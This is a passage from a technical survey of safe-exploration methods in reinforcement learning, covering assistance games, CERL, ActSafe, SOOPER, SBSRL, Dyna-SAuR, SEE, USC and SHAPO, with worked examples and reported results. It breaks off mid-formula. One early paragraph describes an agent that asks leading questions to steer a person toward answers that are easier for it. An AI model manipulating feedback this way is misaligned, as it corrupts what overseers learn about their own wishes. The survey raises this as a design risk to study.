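The case for merging learning with acting is strongest when the agent is uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single policy which both learns about the reward and acts on it can do useful things that a separated design can't. A separated design first learns a reward function from feedback and then optimises it, so its actions can't take account of what it will learn later.

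Suppose a kitchen robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out for an hour and is equally likely to want apple or cherry. The right pie is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and each hour of delay reduces the reward by 3. If the robot guesses now, its expected reward is 5. If it waits to learn the answer before starting, it gets 7. If it makes the pastry now but leaves the fruit until it can ask, it might lose only 1 to delay and get 9. The robot would choose this third plan only if it expected to know more in an hour. It needs no bonus for asking or penalty for irreversible steps, because maximising expected reward, with future learning included, already leads it to ask and to avoid those steps. Feldbaum's dual controller worked on the same principle.

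A designer can get some of this benefit without merging everything. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) lists three aims for an agent unsure of its reward: earning reward now, learning about the reward, and preserving its ability to pursue other goals later. It analyses the last two separately. The paper argues against penalising every plan with a large impact, and in favour of letting the agent start such a plan and pause for more information just before a step that would close off options. The kitchen robot could follow that rule by stopping before it cuts the fruit. The rule keeps uncertainty out of the reward and uses it to decide when to stop and ask, but the agent must recognise the irreversible step in time.

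A merged policy can also influence what it learns. If apple pies are easier to bake, the robot might ask a leading question to get the answer "apple". A planner with an accurate model of people would treat an answer it had prompted as weak evidence, but one with an inaccurate model could take the answer as genuine, and more planning would only make it better at prompting. Collecting feedback separately from pursuing reward removes much of the incentive to prompt convenient answers.

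Computation is a further obstacle, as it was for dual control. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, because planning under uncertainty is intractable in larger ones. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure regret against the best fixed rules for turning what the person knows into a pair of actions. This measure suits tasks that start afresh each time better than tasks in which the first mistake is irreversible.

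## Safe exploration that keeps reward, safety and information apart, 2024 to 2026

The ideal agents of alignment research must guard against harms that nobody has described. Someone training a robot can usually say what harm they fear and often measure it, for example as the energy of a collision. They can then limit that harm separately and leave the reward unchanged. Four algorithms from 2024 to 2026 start from this idea but differ in where they use uncertainty. Yarden As and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich worked on all four, so the changes from one to the next are easy to follow, but the evidence for each algorithm comes from the group that designed it.

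### A budget for harm

All four papers treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected total reward R while keeping expected total cost C within a budget d. They all use a set of simulations called Safety-Gym. In one of its tasks, a robot earns reward by approaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone. Two of the papers run episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25.

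With a penalty, such as Schneider's penalty of a million for a fallen pole, a large enough reward can outweigh any risk. A budget prevents this, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a collision is worth. Most earlier methods for these problems stay within the budget only after they finish learning, which is too late for safe exploration.

However, the budget limits only the average cost per episode. A robot that avoids all hazards in 49 episodes and spends all of the fiftieth in a hazard zone has an average cost of 20, within the budget of 25. Limiting the average may be acceptable when the harm is scraped paint, but not when it is an injury.

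### Pessimism in the limit alone

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, introduced CERL, an algorithm for agents that see only camera images. CERL trains an ensemble of world models and solves

maximise R(π, f) subject to C(π, fᵢ) ≤ d for every model i in the ensemble,

where f is one of the learned models. The model that predicts the highest cost therefore decides whether a policy is safe. The reward term doesn't depend on how much the models disagree.

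CERL enforces the cost budget d by adding a logarithmic barrier to the reward, η log(d − C), where C is the highest predicted cost and η is a small weight. With η = 1, the barrier adds about 3.2 when C is 25 below the budget, adds nothing when C is 1 below, and subtracts about 4.6 when C is 0.01 below. CERL also takes smaller steps near the budget so that its updates don't overshoot. The barrier brings uncertainty into the objective, but it has little effect on policies for which C is well within the budget.

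As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety-Gym tasks with extra obstacles. CERL stayed within the budget throughout learning, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. After 5 million steps, LAMBDA was slightly ahead of CERL on one task, and both were ahead of CPO.

LAMBDA solves the same pessimistic problem as CERL with a different solver, so these results don't show that pessimism made CERL safe. As and colleagues give much of the credit to the barrier method. They also say that a safe explorer has to work out which policies are safe, improve the policy within that set, and enlarge the set. CERL mainly does the first two. It has no rule for gathering data, so its safe set could stop growing, as Safe-UCB's did.

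### Exploring before earning

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, added the missing rule. Their algorithm, ActSafe, has two stages. In the first it ignores reward and runs the safe policy that maximises

E Σ ‖σ(s, a)‖,

the model's epistemic uncertainty summed over the states and actions of an episode. Like OPAX, it plans optimistically. In the second stage it looks for reward.

ActSafe certifies whole policies much as SafeOpt certified single options. It takes a policy it knows is safe, finds that policy's highest expected cost under any plausible model, and adds the most that the cost could rise by switching to a similar policy. Suppose the budget is 25 and the known policy's highest expected cost is 15. A similar policy that could add at most 8 is certified as safe, since 15 + 8 = 23. One that could add 12 isn't certified yet, but it will be if new data lower the known policy's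 highest expected cost from 15 to 12. ActSafe seeks out uncertainty about safe policies because reducing it can enlarge the set of policies certified as safe.

This calculation is too slow for large problems, so the practical version requires a policy's cost to be within the budget in every plausible model. With neural networks, it approximates this requirement by adding a multiple of σ to the cost at each step.

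Uncertainty still affects the reward objective in the second stage. In the theorem, the final policy maximises worst-case reward, while the practical version maximises best-case reward. The theorem's choice sacrifices little reward, because the first stage must continue until the plausible models make nearly the same predictions for every policy the guarantee covers. This can take a very long time, since the bound on the number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

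In simulations with Gaussian processes, ActSafe had ten episodes to learn how a pendulum and a pole on a cart behave. The pendulum had to stay below a certain speed, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. A planner then used the learned model to swing each pole upright. ActSafe stayed within these limits while exploring, but OPAX and a version of ActSafe that checked the limit only on the model's mean prediction did not. Both eventually earned more reward than ActSafe, so pessimism in the constraint prevented violations but reduced the final policy's reward.

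The tests with camera images began with 200,000 steps of data collection during which the agent could act unsafely. After that, ActSafe had much lower safety costs than LAMBDA, CPO and a third method, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The solver mattered here too, because ActSafe no longer stayed within its budget throughout learning when As and colleagues replaced the barrier method with the solver LAMBDA uses.

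Other experiments tested the data rule. On three tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did far better than an agent that only pursued reward. On a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, greedy and random exploration found nothing useful. An agent with an uncertainty bonus in its reward found a working policy, and ActSafe, which kept uncertainty and reward separate, found a better one.

The safety limit sped up exploration on this last task. ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also spent time in unsafe states that offered no reward. The speedup depended on the rewarding states being inside the safe region. If the agent could reach them only through states it couldn't yet certify as safe, the limit would have slowed it down.

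### Falling back on an older policy

ActSafe earns reward only by accident during its first stage, and its guarantee covers only the final policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that pursues reward from the beginning. SOOPER requires a safe but mediocre prior policy, which a designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data.

Before each action, SOOPER predicts what the rest of the episode would cost if the agent took that action and then handed control to the prior policy. To make the prediction pessimistic, it adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step:

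Q(s, a) = E Σ γᵗ (c + λ‖σ‖),

where c is the cost of a step, γ is the discount factor and λ sets the degree of pessimism. The new policy may act at step t only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

The prior policy takes over when the accumulated cost, the predicted further cost and the uncertainty term add up to more than the budget. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 25, the agent has accumulated a cost of 14, the model predicts a further 7, and the uncertainty term is 5. The total is 26, so the prior policy acts. If later data reduce the uncertainty term to 2, the total in the same situation is 23 and the new policy can continue. The agent therefore needs the prior policy less as it learns.

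The switch keeps the agent safe because the agent checks one step ahead. The new policy acts only after the agent has confirmed that the prior policy can finish the episode within the budget from the states the action is likely to reach. Switching only after the whole budget is used up would be too late.

The term λ‖σ‖ has the same form as MOPO's penalty, but SOOPER adds it to the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward. An uncertain policy incurs no penalty as long as its pessimistic cost is within the budget.

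SOOPER trains its new policy in simulated episodes that end whenever this rule would bring in the prior policy. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. Suppose a shortcut would earn 9 but would trigger the switch, after which the prior policy would earn 5. A longer route that never triggers the switch earns 7. If the simulation ignored the switch, the agent would choose the shortcut and actually earn 5. Because the simulated episode ends at the switch, the agent values the shortcut at 5 and learns the longer route. In experiments without these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks, because training gave it no signal that its plans were triggering the prior policy.

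The objective also includes a bonus for uncertainty:

maximise E Σ γᵗ (reward + λ′‖σ‖).

The bonus helps the agent both find reward and enlarge the set of safe policies, so SOOPER needs only one policy and no separate exploration stage. The researchers proved that SOOPER's regret over N episodes grows roughly with the square root of N, apart from a factor that depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. However, the design moves away from keeping reward and information apart, since uncertainty now raises the score of the policy that does the task. On the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus weight left the safe set too small, while a large one made the agent explore so much that it collected less reward. An intermediate weight worked best, and its exact value mattered less the longer the agent ran.

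In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained a prior policy on one version of the dynamics and continued learning on another. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five, and on each it earned at least about as much reward as any other algorithm that also stayed within it. The comparison included SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning.

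SOOPER also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller ran 60 times a second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements. On average over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy, which had been trained in a simulator, and stayed within the cost budget throughout.

The prior policy also guides exploration. In one simulated task, the researchers halved the size of the goal the robot had to find. An agent with a hand-written fallback that only braked remained safe but learned more slowly than one with a prior policy trained on the larger goal. Agents that trained their new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback.

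### Exploration as a constraint

Vignola and colleagues removed the bonus. For each episode n, their algorithm, SBSRL, solves

maximise R(π, μₙ)

subject to C(π, fₙᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model m = 1, …, M,

and U(π, μₙ) ≥ a threshold.

The reward objective R(π, μₙ) is the expected total reward if the world follows the model's mean prediction μₙ plus random noise. It includes no penalty or bonus for model uncertainty, and no worst or best case. This approach is called certainty equivalence. Model uncertainty enters only through the two constraints.

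The safety constraint works as follows:

1. Before learning starts, SBSRL draws M complete models at random from a Gaussian process. Each one is a guess at how the whole world behaves.
2. After each episode, it updates the band of plausible predictions. Where a sampled model predicts something outside the band, SBSRL moves the prediction to the nearest edge.
3. It accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ in all M models.

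If M is large enough, at least one of the samples is probably within a small distance ζ of the truth everywhere. That sample can't be identified, so SBSRL requires a policy to be safe in all of them. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the truth.

The number of samples that the proof requires can be enormous. Suppose a random sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close enough. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such sample, SBSRL needs about 3,000. In a system with twice as many state variables, the chance falls to about 1 in a million and the number rises to about 3 million. Accepting a larger ζ reduces the number but increases the margin, which is

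Δ = ζ√dₓ T²C_max/σ_w,

where dₓ is the number of state variables, T the length of an episode, C_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sample within 0.000005 of the truth. Vignola and colleagues call their bound on M a conservative worst case, and they used only 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes.

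The exploration constraint applies to U(π, μₙ), the model's uncertainty summed along the trajectory given by the mean prediction. Suppose SBSRL is choosing among four policies, with a tightened budget of 24 and an exploration threshold of 2.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Highest cost in any sampled model | Accumulated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 22 | 3 |
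| D | 4 | 15 | 5 |

Policy A might break the safety limit. B has the highest reward of the safe policies but is not informative enough. SBSRL therefore runs C, giving up one unit of reward to get useful data. D would provide even more information, but information beyond the threshold does not affect the choice.

Suppose that, with the data from C, A's highest cost falls to 23 and its accumulated uncertainty falls to 2.5. SBSRL now runs A, which has the highest reward. The exploration constraint does not affect this choice, because A, the greedy policy, is already informative enough.

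An agent with an uncertainty bonus would choose C over B and D at the start only if the bonus weight were between 0.5 and 1.5. With a lower weight it would choose B and learn little, and with a higher one it would choose D and earn little reward. SBSRL's threshold also has to be set correctly, since SBSRL selects C only if the threshold is between 1 and 3. But multiplying all rewards by ten would shift the range for the bonus weight to between 5 and 15 and leave the range for the threshold unchanged.

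### How SBSRL knows when to stop

Eventually, none of the policies that meet the safety constraints will reach the exploration threshold, and the problem will have no solution. The safety constraints alone can always be met, because SBSRL starts with at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every model inside the initial band, and the sampled models never leave that band. So when there is no solution, every policy SBSRL can certify has little uncertainty left. SBSRL then stops exploring, drops the exploration constraint and returns the certified policy with the highest predicted reward.

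In the theorem, the threshold is low enough that the predicted reward of any policy below it is within ε/2 of the true reward. If ε = 1 and the returned policy has a predicted reward of 10, its true reward is at least 9.5. No other certified policy has a higher prediction, so none has a true reward above 10.5. The agent therefore loses at most 1 in reward by using its best estimate. This is a strict version of premise 4 of the separation argument, because SBSRL uses the best estimate to make its final choice only after checking that the estimate is accurate for every policy it could choose.

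The comparison covers only policies the agent can reach from its initial safe ones through gradual changes, with every policy along the way safe by a margin. Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can therefore miss a better option that lies beyond unsafe ones.

In practice, Vignola and colleagues treated the threshold as a setting to tune and kept it fixed during learning. When no policy could meet the threshold, the agent continued without the constraint. If the threshold was too high, the agent soon abandoned the constraint and behaved like a greedy agent. A threshold that was too low slowed learning.

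Their planner for the Gaussian-process experiments also turned both constraints into penalties. It subtracted a multiple of the amount by which a policy violated the safety limit or fell short of the exploration threshold. A policy that met both constraints was not penalized, however uncertain the model was about it, so this differs from penalizing uncertainty itself. But because the penalties were finite, a large enough reward could in principle outweigh a violation.

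### Tests of SBSRL

On the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout learning. An otherwise identical version that enforced the limit only on the mean model broke it on both tasks, which is direct evidence against full separation.

Vignola and colleagues ran these tests with a simpler sampling method than the one in the proof. It draws each step's prediction error independently, an approximation Schneider's planner had made. They then compared it with the method from the proof and with a third method that draws new models after each episode. All three achieved similar final rewards. The first two caused no violations in five runs on either task, while the third caused small violations on the cart-and-pole task.

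A pendulum experiment tested the exploration constraint by comparing SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored without regard to reward for three episodes and one that did so for five. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than both. The constraint made little difference in the first episode, because the agent's model was so uncertain that even the greedy policy was informative. This supports adding exploration only when the greedy policy doesn't explore enough, though the pendulum is a simple system.

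For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. They trained the networks on recorded data, then let the agent learn online in five simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each. SBSRL stayed safe in every task and got more reward than SOOPER. MBPO, a similar learner without extra pessimism about safety, exceeded the limit on some tasks. When SBSRL used the average of the networks' cost predictions instead, it got about as much reward as the full version but didn't reliably stay within the limit. Pessimism about cost therefore seems to have reduced reward very little here, unlike in ActSafe's tests with Gaussian processes.

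SBSRL was also tested on the race car, this time starting from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but slow policy. The safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed within the limit. The version that relied on the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training. Each version was run only three times, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the simulations.

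These experiments test the safety limit much more thoroughly than the reward objective. Several compare a pessimistic limit with one based on the mean prediction, and others vary the bonus or the exploration threshold. None adds an uncertainty penalty to the reward during online learning while leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They show that an agent can do well without such a penalty, but they don't measure how much the penalty would have reduced the reward.

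### Learning without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL both learn in episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start after each attempt. This is easy in a laboratory but not for a robot exploring a mine. An agent that learns in a single continuous run also has to avoid places from which it can't continue safely, a problem Moldovan and Abbeel studied in 2012.

Prajapat and colleagues addressed this setting in *Safe and near-optimal control with online dynamics learning* (2025). According to Vignola and colleagues, their method also treats exploration as a constraint, but within model predictive control, where the controller plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Solving a new optimisation problem at each step takes a lot of computing time. SBSRL avoids this by training a policy between episodes, but it needs resets. The SBSRL paper lists learning without resets as future work.

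### What the guarantees depend on

The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL require a calibrated model, whose band of plausible predictions contains the truth. If the band is too narrow, the real world can be more dangerous than every model the agent checks, so a policy that passes every check may still be unsafe.

An untrained neural network doesn't provide a usable uncertainty band, so ActSafe's image experiments began with 200,000 unprotected steps, about 4 per cent of the total. Other ActSafe experiments replaced these steps with training in a simulator, then changed the robot's motor or the floor's friction. Without pessimism and the barrier method, the agent didn't always stay safe after the change, but pessimism sometimes reduced its reward. Either way, the earliest learning still carries risk, and it takes place in a supervised trial or a simulator.

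A badly calibrated model would especially harm SBSRL because both of its constraints use the same uncertainty estimate. Berger et al. and Wen et al. found that the predictions of image-based world models can agree closely even in unfamiliar places. If SBSRL used such a model, its samples might all show an unfamiliar area as harmless, and the low uncertainty would make it seem that there was nothing to learn there. The agent could then enter the area without caution or stop exploring before learning about it.

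The algorithms also need a safe policy to start from. Without one, SBSRL may find no policy that satisfies its safety constraints, even before the first episode. Its stopping rule would also fail, because the lack of a solution could mean either that the algorithm had learned enough or that it had found no safe policy.

SOOPER's prior policy has to be safe in every model that is plausible at the start, but it doesn't have to earn high reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that SOOPER reached near-optimal reward without breaking the limit from each of three prior policies that differed in caution. SOOPER also stayed safe when disturbances shifted each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without them and the proof assumes a different kind of noise.

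| Algorithm | Reward objective | Safety constraint | Data rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERL | reward in a learned model | cost within the budget in every model of the ensemble | none | none |
| ActSafe | none at first, then worst-case reward in theory and best-case reward in practice | cost within the budget in every plausible model | at first, run the safe policy with the most uncertain trajectory | none during an episode |
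| SOOPER | reward plus an uncertainty bonus, with a low estimate of the prior policy's reward after a switch | cost so far plus pessimistic future cost below the budget | the bonus in the objective | the prior policy acts |
| SBSRL | reward under the mean prediction, with no uncertainty term | cost within a tightened budget in every sampled model | accumulated uncertainty must reach a threshold | none during an episode; if no safe policy reaches the threshold, stop exploring and return the best safe policy |

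## Filters and critics that treat the unknown as dangerous, 2025 to 2026

SOOPER and SBSRL need a safe policy before they can start. An agent can do without one if it has some initial data and a definition of failure, and treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous. This keeps the agent where its model is reliable, but also keeps it out of harmless places it doesn't know. Recent experiments give some idea of how much reward an agent loses this way and how much less of its environment it explores.

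### A filter that forbids the unfamiliar

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies together. A control policy proposes actions, and a filter changes the ones it considers unsafe. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, predicts what each action will do with an ensemble of models. It counts a state and action as certain if the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction is below a threshold. At each step the filter earns

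r = 1 if the state is safe and the model is certain, and −1/(1 − γ) otherwise,

where γ is the discount factor. The simulated run ends at the first negative reward. With γ = 0.99, a filter that never fails earns 100 in total, one that fails on the next step earns −100, and one that fails after about 69 steps breaks even.

Dyna-SAuR's filter therefore receives the same penalty for leaving the certain region as for a crash. This is stricter than SOOPER's fallback rule, which adds uncertainty to a predicted cost and allows an uncertain action if the total stays within the budget. Dyna-SAuR's filter learns to avoid an action whose outcome is too uncertain, even if every model in the ensemble predicts a harmless outcome.

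The filter divides the possible actions in two and allows only one side. In a cart-and-pole task, for example, the action is a push between −1 and 1, and the filter outputs a number u in the same range. The sign of u sets which side the filter allows, and its size sets how strict the filter is. When u is positive, the filter allows only pushes of at least 2u − 1, so a proposed push of −0.8 becomes −0.5 if u = 0.25 and 0.5 if u = 0.75. Training also penalises the size of u, so that the filter interferes as little as possible.

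The control policy maximises the ordinary expected reward of the filtered actions, with no penalty or bonus for uncertainty. Dyna-SAuR is thus a case of separation with a safety constraint. The constraint loosens through a loop:

1. Dyna-SAuR trains the model on all the data so far.
2. It trains the filter in simulation until the filter passes a test.
3. It trains the control policy with the filter in place, partly in the real environment, and adds the new experience to the data.
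4. It returns to step 1. The model is now certain about more states and actions, so the next filter allows more.

Eisele and colleagues ran Dyna-SAuR ten times on each of two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal at the edge of its permitted range, far from any of the initial data. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than either of the other safe methods. The second task used Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six-dimensional actions. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits failures only on average. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method. These counts exclude failures during the other safe methods' initial practice, which lasted as many steps as Dyna-SAuR's initial data contained.

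The filter reduced reward on both tasks compared with a similar model-based learner that had no safety mechanism. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's reward stopped improving, and its certain region grew less than on the cart task. Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in systems with many variables as a limitation and suggest deliberately exploring where the model is uncertain. Dyna-SAuR, like CERL but unlike ActSafe and SBSRL, has no rule for doing so. Its filter loosens only where pursuing reward happens to produce useful data.

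### Where expansion ends

A better data rule would speed up the loop, but the safe set would still eventually stop growing. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) worked out where the growth stops in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their model lists every next state that might follow each state and action. The safe set contains the state-action pairs from which the agent can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs.

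Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest safe set under the current model and gathering data on everything in that set to remove the outcomes that the data rule out. They proved that the safe set never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. When a round changes neither, the set and the model have reached an equilibrium. The agent has then learned all it can from inside the safe set, but not enough to certify anything outside it.

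As in SafeOpt, a smoothness limit L lets the agent draw conclusions about places outside the set. Here L applies to the next state, so the states that two state-action pairs lead to differ by at most L times the distance between the pairs. Suppose states are whole numbers and the agent has seen an action lead to state 10. With L = 1.73, an action one unit away can lead only to 9, 10 or 11. With L = 2, it could also lead to 8 or 12, and if 12 is unsafe, the agent can't try that action.

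The test of SEE used a simulated point moving along a line. Its positions and speeds were whole numbers, and the agent could choose from five pushes. The agent began with an exact model of a small region around rest and a rough model elsewhere. The true value of L was 1.73.

| Starting knowledge | Rounds | Share of the true safe set reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exact within 2 units of rest, L = 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
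| The same, but five times the error elsewhere | 11 | 100% |
| Exact within only 1 unit of rest | 2 | 0.44% |
| Exact only at rest | 1 | 0.04% |
| Exact within 2 units, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Exact within 2 units, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Exact within 2 units, L = 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The agent ended up with either the whole safe set or almost none of it. Overestimating L by 10 per cent only slowed exploration, but overestimating it by 16 per cent ended exploration almost at once. In the earlier SafeOpt example, an agent that doubled L still eventually reached the same boundary. Overcaution does more harm here because each uncertain action must lead to a state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The whole-number grid probably makes the drop more sudden than in a continuous system, since the number of possible outcomes jumps at L = 2.

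On a pendulum, SEE reached 52 per cent of the true safe set, or 10 per cent with a rougher initial model. Some of this shortfall may come from an approximation that SEE uses because finding every outcome the data rule out takes too long.

The equilibrium limits even an agent that measures everything it safely can. As long as the safety limit covers every possible outcome, neither a different reward objective nor a better data rule will get the agent further. An uncertainty penalty in the reward could stop it sooner by discouraging it from measuring parts of the set it has already certified. To get past the equilibrium, the agent needs better initial knowledge or a tighter value of L. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate of L and gradually lowering it, but never below the true value, which the agent doesn't know.

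### A critic that is cautious everywhere

Many safe-learning algorithms train a safety critic instead of computing a safe set. The critic is a network that predicts the total future cost of an action, and the algorithm chooses the policy that maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. The weight λ rises when costs exceed the limit. A critic trained on few accidents tends to underestimate danger, so some designers use a conservative safety critic, which is trained to overestimate costs.

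In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that overestimating cost blurs the difference between dangerous actions and unfamiliar ones. If the critic predicts a high cost almost everywhere, the policy gets little guidance about where the hazards are, and a large λ, the weight on cost, can overwhelm the reward. The designer meant the overestimate to help enforce the safety limit, but it acts as an uncertainty penalty in the control objective because the policy maximises reward minus weighted cost.

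The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is biased toward overestimating cost. The strength of this bias depends on how uncertain the critic is about each example in its data, and doubles where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, USC trains on a substitute cost, which is an average of the costs of similar examples, with closer ones weighted more heavily. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 4, the substitute cost is 1. This makes the critic more confident without any new evidence, so a small hazard surrounded by harmless examples could look safer than it is.

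Bethell and colleagues report that USC reduced safety violations by about 40 per cent. The results they cite for this compare USC with DDPG, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, on a task where a robot car has to press the right button. Comparing USC with the conservative critic is a better test of whether selective pessimism helps. Each cell below gives the average reward per episode during training, then the average cost.

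| Task | Cost limit | DDPG | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

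USC earned more reward than the conservative critic on four of the six tasks, and on three of those four it also had a lower cost. The differences on the two CarGoal tasks are well within the spread between runs. USC still exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks, so it does not guarantee safety.

The harm from blanket caution was more visible after training. In ten test runs on each task, the policy trained with the conservative critic completed CarButton1 seven times and CarButton2 eight times, while USC's policy completed both tasks every time. However, USC's average cost on CarButton1 in these runs was 15.9, twice the conservative critic's 7.9 and three times the limit, so some of its success came from taking more risk.

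### The robot that never crosses

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), which catalogues ways a robot's planning can defeat itself, illustrates the mechanism with a robot on a grid seven cells wide and four high. The robot has mapped the left side as safe, but its goal is on the unmapped right side. The planner penalizes unmapped cells for their uncertainty, and the designer has set this penalty slightly too high. The robot steps right, then down, then back, constantly replanning, but never enters the unmapped area. Howard calls this exploration paralysis.

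Suppose a step inside the mapped area has a cost of 1 and a step across the boundary has a cost of 1.5, including a penalty of 0.5. If the planner looks only a few steps ahead, it doesn't count the reward at the goal, so staying always has the lower cost. The penalty never falls, because the robot never sees what is in the next cell. The turn-off phenomenon has the same cause, but a controller that has turned off does almost nothing, whereas this robot keeps moving, so an engineer who checked only for movement would miss the problem. Howard suggests looking for a robot that replans often and almost never crosses the boundary, even as its need to explore grows.

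This scenario is constructed, not simulated, so it shows how a robot can stall but not how often one would. Howard simulated a related problem in which a robot remembers bad experiences with poisonous food as an extra penalty on certain cells. In one case, the robot walked 12 steps to its food instead of 10 because it was avoiding those cells.

Howard proposes several remedies for exploration paralysis:

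- The planner adds a bonus for entering an unmapped cell, in proportion to how much the robot expects to learn.
- After a set time without crossing, the robot takes the best safe step into the unmapped area and commits to a few more.
- The planner lowers the penalty for regions that have turned out to be less risky than expected.
- A small cost for standing still grows until the robot moves.

The robot can abandon a crossing if the predicted risk is too high. The time limit and this override combine a data rule with a safety limit, as recommended under the separation position. The bonus keeps uncertainty in the objective but rewards it instead of penalizing it. Lowering the penalty can't work alone, because the robot has no experience of a region it avoids. Removing the penalty might not be enough either, as with the delivery robot, because crossing and staying would then score the same.

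Howard also points out that hesitation can be right, for example when there are credible threats in the unmapped area or the robot knows too little to proceed safely. A cat that stops at the door of a new room to sniff and listen is learning about the room, but a hungry cat is stuck if it keeps circling the doorway without picking up any new smells or sounds. By this standard, a robot's caution is reasonable as long as waiting gives it information about what lies ahead.

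### Pessimism in the policy update

Dyna-SAuR and SEE use uncertainty only to restrict what the agent may do, and USC is an attempt to stop caution about safety from swamping the reward. *SHAPO* is a more direct challenge to separation because it makes every policy update pessimistic, including the part that concerns reward. It modifies algorithms that improve a policy in small steps, each along the gradient, the direction in which reward minus weighted cost rises fastest. The modified update has four steps:

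1. Compute the gradient for the current policy.
2. Change the policy slightly in the direction that makes it worse, with a limit δ on how far its behaviour may shift.
3. Compute the gradient for this worse policy.
4. Use that gradient to update the original policy.

If the uncertainty about the policy's parameters follows a normal distribution, the worse policy is the most likely version of the policy whose return is no better than a chosen low quantile α.

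The change mainly affects rare actions. The agent learns faster from those that turn out badly and more slowly from those that turn out well. In a simplified case with one normally distributed action and δ = 0.005, an action three standard deviations from the policy's average changes the policy about 30 per cent more than under the usual update if it turns out badly, and about 24 per cent less if it turns out well. For an action one standard deviation away, the difference is about 1 per cent. In the experiments, a much smaller δ of 0.0001 most often worked best, and it reduces both of the larger differences to about 4 per cent.

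The researchers added this update to existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on two Safety-Gym tasks and two walking robots, with five runs of each. In every comparison it improved safety, reward or both. It also made episodes with very high costs less common. Applying a similar adjustment only to the critic didn't make exploration safer and sometimes raised costs.

These results contradict the idea that pessimism in the objective must reduce performance. The pessimism was mild, however, and the agents acted partly at random, so they kept trying unusual actions and collecting data on them. The delivery robot in the earlier example had no such source of data. The benefit also depended on having failures to avoid, and the update helped little with HalfCheetah, which can't fall. The experiments didn't compare the update with a method that puts the same pessimism in a safety constraint,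 so they don't show that the objective is the better place for it.

*SHAPO* also discusses how pessimism should change during learning. The limit and the quantile are linked by

δ = z²/(2n),

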